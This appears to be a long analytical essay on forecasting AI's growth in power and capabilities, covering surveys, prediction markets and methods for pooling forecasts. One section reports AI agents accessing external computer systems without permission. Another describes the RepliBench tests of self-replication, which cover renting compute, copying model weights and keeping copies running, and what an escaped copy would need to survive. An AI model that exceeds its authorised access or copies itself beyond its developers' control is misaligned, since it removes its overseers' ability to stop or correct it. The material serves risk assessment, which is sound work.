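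An AI's political influence depends as much on how many voters it reaches as on how persuasive it is. If a campaign's AI talked with one voter in ten, and each conversation had a lasting effect of 1.9 points on a 100-point scale, the electorate's average attitude would move by about 0.2 points. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, and repeated conversations might have a much larger effect, but nobody has tested whether the effects build up. The AI in these experiments also argued for whatever position the researchers assigned. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore expect that much of the power could go to large organisations that use such systems, or to the companies that decide which positions their models will argue for.

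Governments can also give an AI system a public function directly. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a "minister" for public procurement and said it would take over decisions on government contracts. A presidential decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running it. Diella is evidence that a government will announce such a role, but the title doesn't show whether the system chooses the winning bids or prepares papers for officials who do. To find out, a forecaster would need to know how often officials overrule the system and who can change its instructions.

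Legal personhood would let an AI system own property and sue in its own name, but lawmakers have mostly moved away from it. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the European Commission consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most advanced robots, but the Commission didn't propose one. Idaho passed a law against recognising AI as a legal person in 2022, and Utah did the same in 2024. These laws make an AI system less likely to hold wealth openly, but they hardly affect one that advises a minister or trades through its owner's account.

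### Losing influence gradually

Delegation could also add up to a large transfer of power that nobody chose. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state even if AI improves only step by step and no system is hostile. Governments now need citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, so they have a reason to keep citizens reasonably content. That reason would weaken if AI did the work and produced the revenue.

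*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one catastrophic risk as a sequence of events. AI becomes capable, firms use it widely, people lose their jobs, and many can no longer afford basic necessities. According to the paper, most of the work of managing this risk will probably come late in the sequence, such as making sure that people's needs are met, because no single system causes the outcome.

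People might not let a sequence like this continue. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that these accounts all assume that technological progress will be uninterrupted. Voters who lost their jobs would probably demand taxes on AI or limits on its use. Strikes or a collapse in consumer spending could also cut off the investment that pays for better models. The usual reply is that any country that slowed down alone would fall behind its competitors. This is a serious concern for armies and exports, but less so for courts, pensions and local government, where a country can keep people in charge without becoming much less competitive.

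The argument also includes no rate of decline and no threshold, so it can't be used to predict a date. A forecaster can make parts of it testable by asking what share of a government's revenue will come from taxes on wages in 2035, or whether a ministry could go back to human decisions within a month if its AI system failed. If several large ministries lost that ability, it would be good evidence for the argument, even if every official still had a job.

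### Power taken without permission

Evidence about unauthorised power became much stronger in 2026. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed other cases in which their agents accessed external computer systems without permission. Some happened during misconfigured tests of hacking skills, and at least one happened during training.

Measured against the four conditions, these agents had the ability to get in, and human mistakes helped give them access. They acted without authority. They had no way to keep going once people intervened, because they ran on computers that their developers controlled and could shut down.

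A system that could copy itself onto other computers would be harder to stop. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests that divides self-replication into obtaining money and computers, stealing the model's weights (the numbers that define it), running the copy elsewhere and keeping it running. The best models tested could rent computers and copy weights past simple security, but they had trouble passing identity checks and setting up lasting copies. Those models are now well over a year old, so their failures are weak evidence of what systems can't do in late 2026.

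The headline results counted a task as a success if a model completed it at least once in ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, a 50 percent chance of at least one success in ten corresponds to a success rate of only about 7 percent per attempt. That rate may be enough for renting a computer, because an agent can keep trying, but it is much less useful for stealing model weights if the first failure sets off an alarm.

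A copy that needed rented chips at $20 an hour would also have to earn or steal about $175,000 a year to keep running. Carlsmith likewise stresses that getting and keeping power is much harder than seeking it, since a system may need money and human help while other AI systems are trying to track it down. Forecasters should therefore assign a lower probability to a copy surviving for a year than to one escaping for an afternoon.

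### What incident counts can show

One confirmed case shows that something can happen. Estimating how often it happens is much harder, because the public hears only about incidents that someone noticed and chose to report. Suppose companies reported 4 unauthorised intrusions one year and 12 the next. If the share that became public rose from 10 to 30 percent, the true number was 40 in both years.

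The incident count also has to be compared with how much agents are used. If the number of agent runs grew from 1 million to 10 million, reported incidents fell from 4 per million runs to 1.2. If the share of incidents reported also stayed the same, agents became safer per run even though total incidents tripled. The rate is useful for judging a model's behaviour, but how much harm to prepare for depends on the total.

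Companies also disclose incidents unevenly. A company that reports five incidents may have worse agents than one that reports none, or it may have better monitoring. Ranking companies by the number of incidents they report would penalize those that monitor their agents most closely.

Comparing two separate sources can give a rough estimate of how many incidents both missed, a method ecologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose a developer finds 12 intrusions in its own logs, outside organisations report 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The developer found 6 of the 10 outside cases, so it probably finds about 60 percent of all cases. That implies a total of about 12/0.6, or 20, which is four more than the 16 on the two lists combined. The estimate assumes that the two sources find cases independently. In practice, noisy attacks will appear on both lists and careful ones on neither,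 so the true total is probably higher, and the missing cases may well be the most important.

### Scenarios and war games

Scenario exercises help planners think of roles that AI systems have not yet played, which incident records can't show. CFG gave each of its five scenarios two endings and chose the scenarios partly to be diverse and thought-provoking, so the ten endings don't each have a 10 percent chance. If four of the ten involve a loss of human control, that reflects CFG's choices and doesn't measure how likely such a loss is.

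A scenario is more useful to a forecaster as a source of conditions to assess separately than as a single prediction. In CFG's ending about hackers with uncensored agents, outsiders break the safeguards of a freely released model in December 2027, and governments ban such releases after a wave of automated attacks. That whole sequence is very unlikely, but a forecaster can ask separately whether a developer will release a model that strong, how long its safeguards will last, and whether criminals need that model at all. If criminals could use stolen or rented models instead, automated attacks are much more likely than the full scenario.

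War games add competing players to a written scenario. Players might represent the American and Chinese governments and an AI company, while a referee announces that one government's model can now break into the other's military networks. Such games are good for finding moves that a single author would miss, such as a company threatening to withdraw its model during a crisis.

The results of these games still can't serve as probabilities. An AI system might end up running air defences in seven games out of ten only because the designers gave players too little time to do anything else. Players also know that nobody will die. The same few dozen experts may attend most of the games, and ten games with similar players and the same opening are closer to one observation than to ten.

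Sarma and colleagues recommend combining scenarios with conditional forecasts, because a government can't tell from a 20 percent chance of some event whether its own decisions would change that chance. Based on the air-defence game, forecasters could ask how likely a major air force is to remove human approval for firing at aircraft by 2032, and how likely that would be if its main rival had already done so. If the answers are 10 and 40 percent, an agreement between the rivals may be worth more than another year of research on the technology.

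## Asking researchers, forecasters and markets

A forecaster has to rely on people's judgment to answer a question about air defences in 2032, because extending a trend can't answer it and there are few past cases to count. AI researchers, practised forecasters and traders have all made predictions about advanced AI, and enough of the short-range ones can now be checked to compare their records. Most of them expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, but they were right that it would have little effect on the economy by now.

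### Early polls and predictions

In 1972, the AI researcher Donald Michie polled people at a lecture series in London. Most thought that something like human-level machine intelligence would take at least 50 years, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). They seem to have been right, but their answer doesn't show how much longer than 50 years they expected it to take.

People who published predictions tended to give nearer dates. In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 257 AI predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of the dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Experts' dates resembled those of non-experts, and predictions current in 2012 resembled those that had already failed. A date about 20 years away is convenient because it is close enough to interest readers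 and far enough away that few will check it. But the collection includes only published predictions, and someone who thought AI was centuries away had little reason to write about it.

Surveyors can reduce this problem by choosing whom to ask, though people still choose whether to answer. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) found that the median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by around 2040 to 2050. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) reports that only 29 of the survey's 170 respondents came from the 100 most cited authors in AI, while 72 had attended a conference on AGI. The conference group also had the highest response rate. People who work on AGI probably expect it sooner than other researchers do, so the median depended heavily on which groups answered.

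### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts invites every author it can find who has published in certain leading AI conferences or journals to take its surveys. It used two conferences for its first two surveys and has used six conferences and journals since.

| Answers collected | Researchers invited | Response rate | Respondents | Even chance of HLMI by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 | 21% | 352 | 2061 |
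| 2022 | About 4,300 | 17% | 738 | 2059 (later given as 2060) |
| 2023 | About 20,000 | 15% | 2,778 | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 19,874 | 10% | 1,580 | 2042 |

The 2016 sample comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) and the 2059 date from AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022). AI Impacts did not publish the latest results until September 2026, so the 2042 date reflects what researchers thought almost two years ago, before most of the progress that earlier sections describe. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article about the latest results, reports that 2,052 people responded and that the survey team then removed those it had invited by mistake.

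AI Impacts randomly gives each respondent one of two forms of the question. The fixed-probabilities form asks for the years by which HLMI will have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of existing. The fixed-years form asks how likely HLMI is within 10 years, within 20 years and by a later date. The researchers fit a smooth curve through each person's three answers, average the curves, and report the year in which the average reaches 50 percent. If three respondents put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 90, 50 and 10 percent respectively, the survey would report 2047, even though two of them gave probabilities far from 50 percent.

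The two forms of the question produce different curves, though they should produce the same one. In the 2016 survey, people asked when the chance would reach 50 percent gave a median of 40 years, while people asked for the probability within 40 years gave a median of 30 percent. The reported date is a compromise between these answers, and there is no way to tell which is closer to what researchers believe. Wording also affects answers about danger. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38 and 51 percent of the 2023 respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

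In the latest survey, the forecasts for HLMI and full automation of labour are still far apart, at 2042 and 2098. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the two and reporting a range instead of a median. For the 2023 data, this gives a 20 percent chance by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. This is a more honest summary than a median, though it combines contradictory answers.

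Todd reports another contradiction in the December 2024 survey, whose median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Solving such a problem is a task, so machines that can do every task by 2042 should be able to do it by then. Different people answered each question, and AI Impacts doesn't calculate its HLMI date as a simple median, but the 12-year gap still suggests that many respondents answered without comparing the two questions.

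### Who answers, and how well they have done

The low response rates matter less than they seem to. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress and offered payment (about $50 in 2023) so that people without strong opinions would also take part. A rate of about 10 percent is normal for a survey sent to 20,000 people. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the 2023 survey may still have over-represented alarmed researchers. However, the median risk given for extinction or a similar outcome was 5 percent both among all respondents and among those who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines.

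The known gaps in the sample probably make the HLMI date too late. Researchers who did their undergraduate studies in Asia were less likely to respond in 2023, and they expected HLMI sooner. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because these companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts samples from.

The surveys' short-range record is mixed. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the 2016 respondents' dates for specific milestones and judged them "just right" overall. The 2022 respondents did worse, expecting AI to need years to write a good high school history essay, which ChatGPT did within months. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the 2023 respondents gave at least an even chance that AI could build a payment website from scratch by 2028. Agents had already written a web browser by early 2026,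 so this date was probably about two years too late.

Different people answered each time, so it isn't clear how much of the latest shift, from 2047 to 2042, is a real change of opinion. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey in which some of the 2016 respondents answered again. Their date moved from 2062 to 2076, while new respondents in 2019 gave 2060. The group was too small for the change to be statistically significant, but it shows how unstable such dates can be.

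The longer shift from 2061 to 2042 is harder to dismiss. If researchers had kept saying that HLMI was 45 years away, their date would have moved to 2069 by 2024. Instead, the predicted wait fell from 45 years to 18. A sceptic could reply that 18 years is still within the window that Armstrong and Sotala found to be common among forecasts.

Newer polls are much weaker evidence. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews. About 22 percent thought AGI already existed and another 24 percent expected it within two years, but 52 percent thought it required a fundamental breakthrough. The poll defined AGI as matching a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, which is far easier to achieve than HLMI.

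### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute tried a slower method in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the experts as specialists in subjects relevant to existential risk. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed their answers within their own group, then debated in teams that mixed superforecasters and experts, and finally read another team's reasoning. They could win prizes for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Over the months of debate, the two groups moved only slightly closer to agreement on the risk from AI.

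By 2025, the institute knew the answers to 38 of the 172 questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI then achieved:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, an exam in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
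| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Rapid progress in language models drove all four results, so they are not independent. If they were, the probability of all four would be the product of each column. The experts' product is about 65 times the superforecasters', which would be very strong evidence that the experts understood AI better. If the four results amount to one observation, the evidence favours the experts by a factor of between two and four, the range of the ratios in the individual rows.

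Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. Experts expected more progress in their own fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. For the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The experts' lead on AI is therefore weaker evidence of forecasting skill, since specialists who are usually optimistic about their own technology will do well whenever it advances quickly.

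Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and another that extended the current trend. The median forecast was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. Anyone who quotes a panel's forecast should therefore compare it with a trend line, if one is available.

### The LEAP panel

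Since the summer of 2025, the same institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. Unlike the AI Impacts surveys, LEAP can track the same people over time and show which of them changed their minds.

LEAP's survey of April and May 2026 defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, if the panel does agree by then, there is a 25 percent chance that it does so by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. The unconditional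 chances are therefore roughly 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065.

Asking experts to predict what their panel will agree on removes the need to choose a judge, but readers can misunderstand the resulting figures. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reported that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of a "rapid" AI scenario by 2030. The experts had actually predicted what share of the panel would say that reality most resembled this scenario. An expert who is sure that progress will be slower might still expect 23 percent of colleagues to disagree. After titotal and others criticized this mistake in response to *Introducing LEAP*, the forum post announcing the panel, the institute corrected its report.

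The medians also don't show how much the experts disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half the total variation in the forecasts to disagreement between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. For example, the median expert gave AI a 60 percent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The figure was 81 percent among the most optimistic quarter of experts and 30 percent among the most pessimistic quarter.

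### Metaculus and prediction markets

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus. For a question about dates, each participant enters a probability distribution, and the site calculates a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. When the question resolves, the site awards points under a rule that, like the Brier score, rewards participants for reporting the probabilities they believe. Some tournaments also offer prize money.

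In July 2026, Metaculus's median for the "first general AI system" was October 2032, about 15 years before the LEAP superforecasters' conditional median of 2047. Part of the gap comes from the definitions, because passing Metaculus's fixed set of tests is easier than outperforming good professionals in every office job, as LEAP's definition requires. Metaculus also attracts people who already follow AI closely, as did the AGI conference where Müller and Bostrom surveyed attendees.

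Open Philanthropy analysed a Metaculus tournament that offered cash prizes for forecasting AI progress. Participants underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated it on several other measures. According to the analysis, earlier work found that Metaculus forecasters did better than chance on AI questions but worse than on the site's questions in general.

On a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. If a contract costs 30 cents, a trader who thinks the event has a 50 percent chance expects to profit by buying it, and buying pushes the price up. People who know more have a reason to trade more, so the price can reflect information that a poll would miss. Manifold uses play money, which weakens this incentive.

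Distant payoffs weaken it much more. Suppose a contract pays out after $T$ years, safe investments earn a yearly return $r$, and the market pays no interest on the money that traders tie up. A trader who thinks the event has probability $p$ will neither buy nor bet against the contract as long as its price is between

$$\frac{p}{(1+r)^T} \quad \text{and} \quad 1-\frac{1-p}{(1+r)^T}$$

If traders can earn 5 percent a year elsewhere, someone who gives an event a 50 percent chance stays out of a one-year contract when the price is between 48 and 52 cents. With a 20-year contract, she stays out anywhere between 19 and 81 cents. When an event is unlikely, the price can rise even further above a trader's estimate before she bets against it. A trader who gives AGI a 5 percent chance within 20 years wouldn't bet against it until the price rose above 64 cents, so an observer could learn almost nothing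 about traders' beliefs from a price of 40 cents.

Paying interest on traders' money largely fixes this. But people who expect AGI to make them rich or kill them have little reason to want money after it arrives, so they would pay too little for a contract on AGI, however likely they think it is. Markets are therefore more useful for events in the next year or two, such as whether a particular company will release a model.

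Metaculus doesn't tie up money, but few people will work hard today for points they won't receive until 2045. The persuasion tournament and LEAP avoid the wait by rewarding or asking for predictions of what other people will say, but a group can then score well by agreeing on a wrong answer.

### Scoring the last eighteen months

In October 2026, Todd compared the main groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. He concluded that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, that AI experts did somewhat better, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He says his own forecasts were also too slow. The table adds some results from Epoch AI and the Forecasting Research Institute.

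| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard maths problems), end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking tasks), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80 percent time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (LEAP experts), 3.5 (superforecasters), 3 (public) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

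The first three forecasts are medians from a separate survey on progress in 2025, which Epoch AI reviews in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* They are an exception to Todd's conclusion that almost everyone's forecasts were far too slow. The FrontierMath forecast was nearly exact, and Epoch considers the median good for most benchmarks apart from Cybench. Epoch's figure confirms Todd's statement that AI had reached about 40 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2025.

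According to the institute, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, while the survey was still open, and this exceeded only the public's median forecast. That slightly corrects Todd's account, which says that most people expected 3 hours by the end of 2026 and that AI reached this in April.

Later results support his broader point. METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more at 50 percent success and 3.1 hours at 80 percent. If the ratio is similar for GPT-6 Astra, a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours implies an 80 percent horizon of nearly 8 hours. Astra's result is secondhand and the ratio may differ, but the LEAP medians for reaching 8 hours, 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters, look too late.

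The experts' forecast for the end of 2026 is close to what the older trend implied. Starting from 1.5 hours on 20 April and doubling every seven months gives 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The faster trend, doubling every four months, gives about 6.4 hours, close to Todd's forecast of 6. Todd says that in early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the two trends.

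He also says he misread benchmark scores by expecting them to rise by equal numbers of percentage points. In log-odds, the move from 2 to 40.7 percent on FrontierMath during 2025 was a gain of 3.5, and another gain of that size would bring the score to 96 percent by the end of 2026. But OpenAI's o3 had raised the score to 24 percent just before 2025 began. From there, the gain during 2025 was only 0.8, and repeating it gives 60 percent. The right starting point wasn't obvious at the time, but both calculations come closer to the result than 32 percent does.

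The largest errors were in mathematics. Todd had given AI a 7 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem or something similar by December 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, though mathematicians may need years to validate the proof formally. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people who had expected progress this fast. He predicted it in July 2025, and Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

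Company leaders' forecasts are harder to score because they are usually public remarks without probabilities. Todd says that someone who read the leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well. Nobody has tested whether the same correction works for longer forecasts, but if it did, predictions made in 2025 of human-level AI between 2026 and 2029 would mean a date between 2026 and 2037.

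Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. They deserve some credit, but a rule that always predicts no change would have been right too. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies' annualised revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high. Forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI capabilities would improve, but there is little sign so far that they have made the same mistake about economic transformation, which the economists' panel expected to take decades.

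### From eighteen months to twenty years

Short-range errors may be a poor guide to how much to correct long forecasts. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to reach 97 percent on FrontierMath in 2030. It reached 94 percent after about 13 months instead of more than five years, roughly five times as fast. Applying the same factor to the LEAP experts' median of 2050 would cut the wait from 24 years to about five and move the median to 2031.

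This correction is far too simple, because AGI under LEAP's definition also requires progress on work that no program can check. Suppose a forecaster attributes 10 of the 24 years to progress on checkable tasks and 14 to everything else. If the checkable part goes five times as fast, it takes two years and the total falls to 16, which gives 2042. The split is a guess, but it illustrates that the recent surprises bear on the checkable part of the forecast. They provide very little evidence about how long firms or governments will take to hand over authority.

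In the persuasion tournament, the people who were most accurate on short-range questions did not hold consistently different views about long-range risks from those who were less accurate, so we can't use their scores to determine which long-range view is right. Tetlock's 25-year study found that specialists had an advantage on nuclear proliferation but not on borders, so long-range skill in one subject may not carry over to another.

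Panelists have revised their long-range views only slightly. LEAP asked them in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026 how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These revisions are reasonable if the surprises were mostly about benchmarks, but probably too small if faster progress in coding and mathematics also speeds up AI research, as METR's evidence from Anthropic suggests.

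More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent. The result will favour the experts by nine to one if he has, but the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to one (0.99 to 0.91) if he hasn't, so a few more uneventful years would be only weak evidence that the superforecasters were right.

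### Who has reason to shade an answer

Company leaders have the clearest motives to slant their forecasts. Promising AGI soon helps them raise money and recruit staff, and it can support a sincere warning about danger. They may prefer to describe the same systems to a regulator or a court as ordinary software. University researchers can have a motive to play down rapid progress if it makes their methods obsolete, or to exaggerate it if they need grants. A trader who holds contracts on AGI gains when others become more excited about it. Todd writes a newsletter about AGI and had already argued that it might arrive by 2030, so his conclusion that others' forecasts were too slow suits him, though he published his own mistakes too.

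Survey respondents have less reason to mislead anyone, but they also have little reason to think hard, because AI Impacts pays them the same for any answer and the survey takes about 15 minutes. AI Impacts says there is little reason to consider the forecasts highly reliable. Superforecasters have reputations to protect, and a famous wrong prediction of AGI could hurt them more than being slightly too slow to predict it along with everyone else.

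A forecaster's motive is a reason to check a forecast, not to reject it. Someone who ignored company leaders because they had something to sell would have predicted the past 18 months less accurately. The leaders' longer-term forecasts deserve more suspicion. If a leader promises a better model within six months and it doesn't appear, customers will soon be disappointed, but a leader who promises AGI by 2029 can raise money for three years before anyone knows whether the forecast was right.

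## Combining the estimates and revising them

A forecaster who has gathered several estimates, and allowed for the motives behind them, must then combine them into one probability. Suppose she wants the probability that, by the end of 2028, some large retailer will let AI agents sign $1 billion of supply contracts in a single year without a person approving each one. All the numbers here are invented. Large firms have rarely handed over decisions of this size so quickly, which gives her a base rate of 3 percent. Extending recent growth in the value of contracts that agents sign gives 60 percent, and a panel of experts gives 15 percent. She trusts the trend most, so she gives it a weight of 0.5, the panel 0.4 and the base rate 0.1.

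### Two ways to average

The simplest rule is a weighted average of the probabilities:

$$0.1 \times 3\% + 0.5 \times 60\% + 0.4 \times 15\% \approx 36\%$$

The main alternative is the weighted geometric mean of the odds. She converts each probability $p_i$ to odds, $p_i/(1-p_i)$, raises the odds to the power of the weight $w_i$, and multiplies the results:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \prod_i \left(\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{w_i} = 0.031^{0.1} \times 1.5^{0.5} \times 0.176^{0.4} \approx 0.43$$

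Odds of 0.43 to 1 correspond to a probability of 30 percent.

The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the first rule for cases where one of several models is roughly right and nobody knows which. Each model's weight is then the chance that it is the right one. The post also shows that the second rule can give probabilities that don't add up to 100 percent. Suppose exactly one of three things must happen, and each of three experts gives 50 percent to a different one and 25 percent to each of the others. The geometric mean of the odds gives each outcome 32.5 percent, for a total of 97.5. A forecaster who uses the second rule to pool dates should therefore pool the chances that the event happens by 2028, by 2035 and so on, then subtract to get the chance for each period.

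The geometric mean of the odds makes more sense for combining forecasts from people who have each weighed all the evidence. If they all agree that some news should multiply the odds by four, they get the same answer whether they revise their forecasts before or after pooling, which in this example is 63 percent. With the weighted average, revising first gives 61 percent and pooling first gives 70 percent. The difference arises because news that makes the event more likely is also evidence for the methods that gave it a higher probability, so a forecaster who averages probabilities has to revise the weights too.

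The two rules also respond differently to extreme estimates. If the base rate were 0.01 percent instead of 3, the weighted average would stay at 36 percent, but the other rule would give 20 instead of 30. That sensitivity helps if the extreme estimate reflects real knowledge and hurts if it is a mistake. An average can also be distorted by a mistaken estimate, if it is much higher than the rest. In an example from a commenter on the post, nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth says one in ten, so the average is one in 100, which would make the ticket look worth buying.

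Another commenter says that on Metaculus's yes-or-no questions, averaging log-odds (equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds) or taking the median consistently beats averaging probabilities. This is useful evidence about how to combine different people's forecasts, but less useful for combining estimates from different methods. In the retail example, the trend and the base rate rely on opposite assumptions about whether fast growth will overcome firms' reluctance to delegate, so the weighted average is easier to defend. The weights matter at least as much as the rule, since changing them to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 lowers the average from 36 to 27 percent, a bigger change than switching rules makes.

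### Estimates that share their evidence

When forecasts agree, the right combined estimate depends on whether they rest on the same evidence. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who start at 50 percent, find separate evidence against a claim, and each end up at 25 percent. Each expert's evidence cuts the odds by a factor of three, so together the evidence justifies odds of 1 to 9, or 10 percent. If both experts had relied on the same report, the combined estimate would still be 25 percent.

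The course slides *Aggregating Forecasts* use similar reasoning to argue that three forecasts of 75 percent usually justify a group forecast above 75 percent. If the three people began at even odds and relied on completely separate evidence, the group forecast would be 96 percent. Pushing a group's forecast towards 0 or 100 percent is called extremizing, and it makes the forecast overconfident when people have already heard each other's reasons.

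Surveys, prediction markets and computing models have all moved towards earlier dates, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Researchers, traders and modellers all follow the same model releases and many of the same charts. Sarma and colleagues treat the shift as a stronger signal because they consider the methods independent, but they also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can make their errors coincide.

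A simple formula shows how much agreement is worth. If $n$ estimates have errors of the same typical size, and the correlation between any two errors is $\rho$, their average is as accurate as the average of this many independent estimates:

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Five estimates with a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and adding more like them could never raise that above 1.25. If each is typically wrong by two years, averaging the five cuts the error only to 22 months, compared with about 11 months for five independent estimates.

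Nobody knows the correlations between AI forecasts well enough to put much trust in a result that depends on them. But a forecaster can write down the main data behind each estimate and group the estimates that share a source. If four calculations use Anthropic's internal index, she should combine them first and give the group one weight. She should also ask what the panel had read. If its members had already seen the trend line, pooling their forecast with the trend counts the trend twice.

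### Room for all the models being wrong

A weighted average can't fall outside the range of the estimates that go into it, even if they all share a mistake. One remedy is for the forecaster to reserve some weight for the possibility that every method is wrong, and to use for that case the probability she would give the event if she had never seen the methods. In the retail example, reserving 20 percent of the weight and using a probability of 10 percent for that case lowers the forecast from 36 to 31 percent.

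The reserve matters most when a model is very confident. The model used by Lifland and colleagues, for example, gave less than 4 percent to the acceleration that METR then reported. A forecaster who kept 10 percent in reserve, and gave such an acceleration a 50 percent chance if the model was wrong, would have started at 8.6 percent. With the invented reliability figures from the earlier example, METR's report would have raised her probability to 36 percent, compared with 20 percent without the reserve.

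No formula sets the size of the reserve, but forecasters can get some guidance from past forecasts. If three in ten results fell outside ranges that should have contained nine in ten, the ranges were too narrow, and the forecaster should make new ones wider or reserve more.

### Revising by Bayes' rule

A forecast with a deadline should change even when nothing happens. If the risk is constant, a 36 percent chance over two years means a 20 percent chance in each year (1 − 0.8² = 0.36). If 2027 passes without the event, the forecaster should begin 2028 at 20 percent. If she had instead assigned 10 of the 36 points to 2027 and 26 to 2028, she would begin 2028 at 26/90, or 29 percent.

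Now suppose she is at 20 percent in January 2028, when a large insurer offers to cover losses from contracts that agents sign. She had decided beforehand that such an offer would appear by then in 60 percent of the cases where the event happens by the end of 2028, and in 15 percent of the cases where it doesn't. The offer is therefore four times likelier if the event is near. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.6}{0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.15} = 0.5$$

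The calculation is easier in odds. A probability of 20 percent is odds of 1 to 4, and multiplying those odds by four gives even odds, or 50 percent.

She should also work out what she would believe if no insurer made an offer. Her probability would then fall to 10.5 percent. Before January she thought an offer had a 24 percent chance, so the weighted average of her two possible revised forecasts was 0.24 × 50 + 0.76 × 10.5, or about 20 percent, which was her original forecast. Consistent forecasts always average out this way, so someone who expects next month's news to raise her forecast on average should raise it now.

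If a second insurer copies the first, she shouldn't multiply her odds by four again, which would take her from 50 to 80 percent. A rival might well follow whether or not the event is near. If she puts the chance of that at 90 percent when the event is near and 80 percent when it isn't, her estimate rises only from 50 to 53 percent.

The hard part of revising an estimate is judging how likely the evidence was. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, lower than Lifland and colleagues' estimate. He worries that since METR's report some people treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He also thinks many of the revisions were months late. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, for instance, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi. Both complaints are consistent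 with Bayes' rule, since the report should have greatly changed the forecasts only of people who had thought such a finding unlikely.

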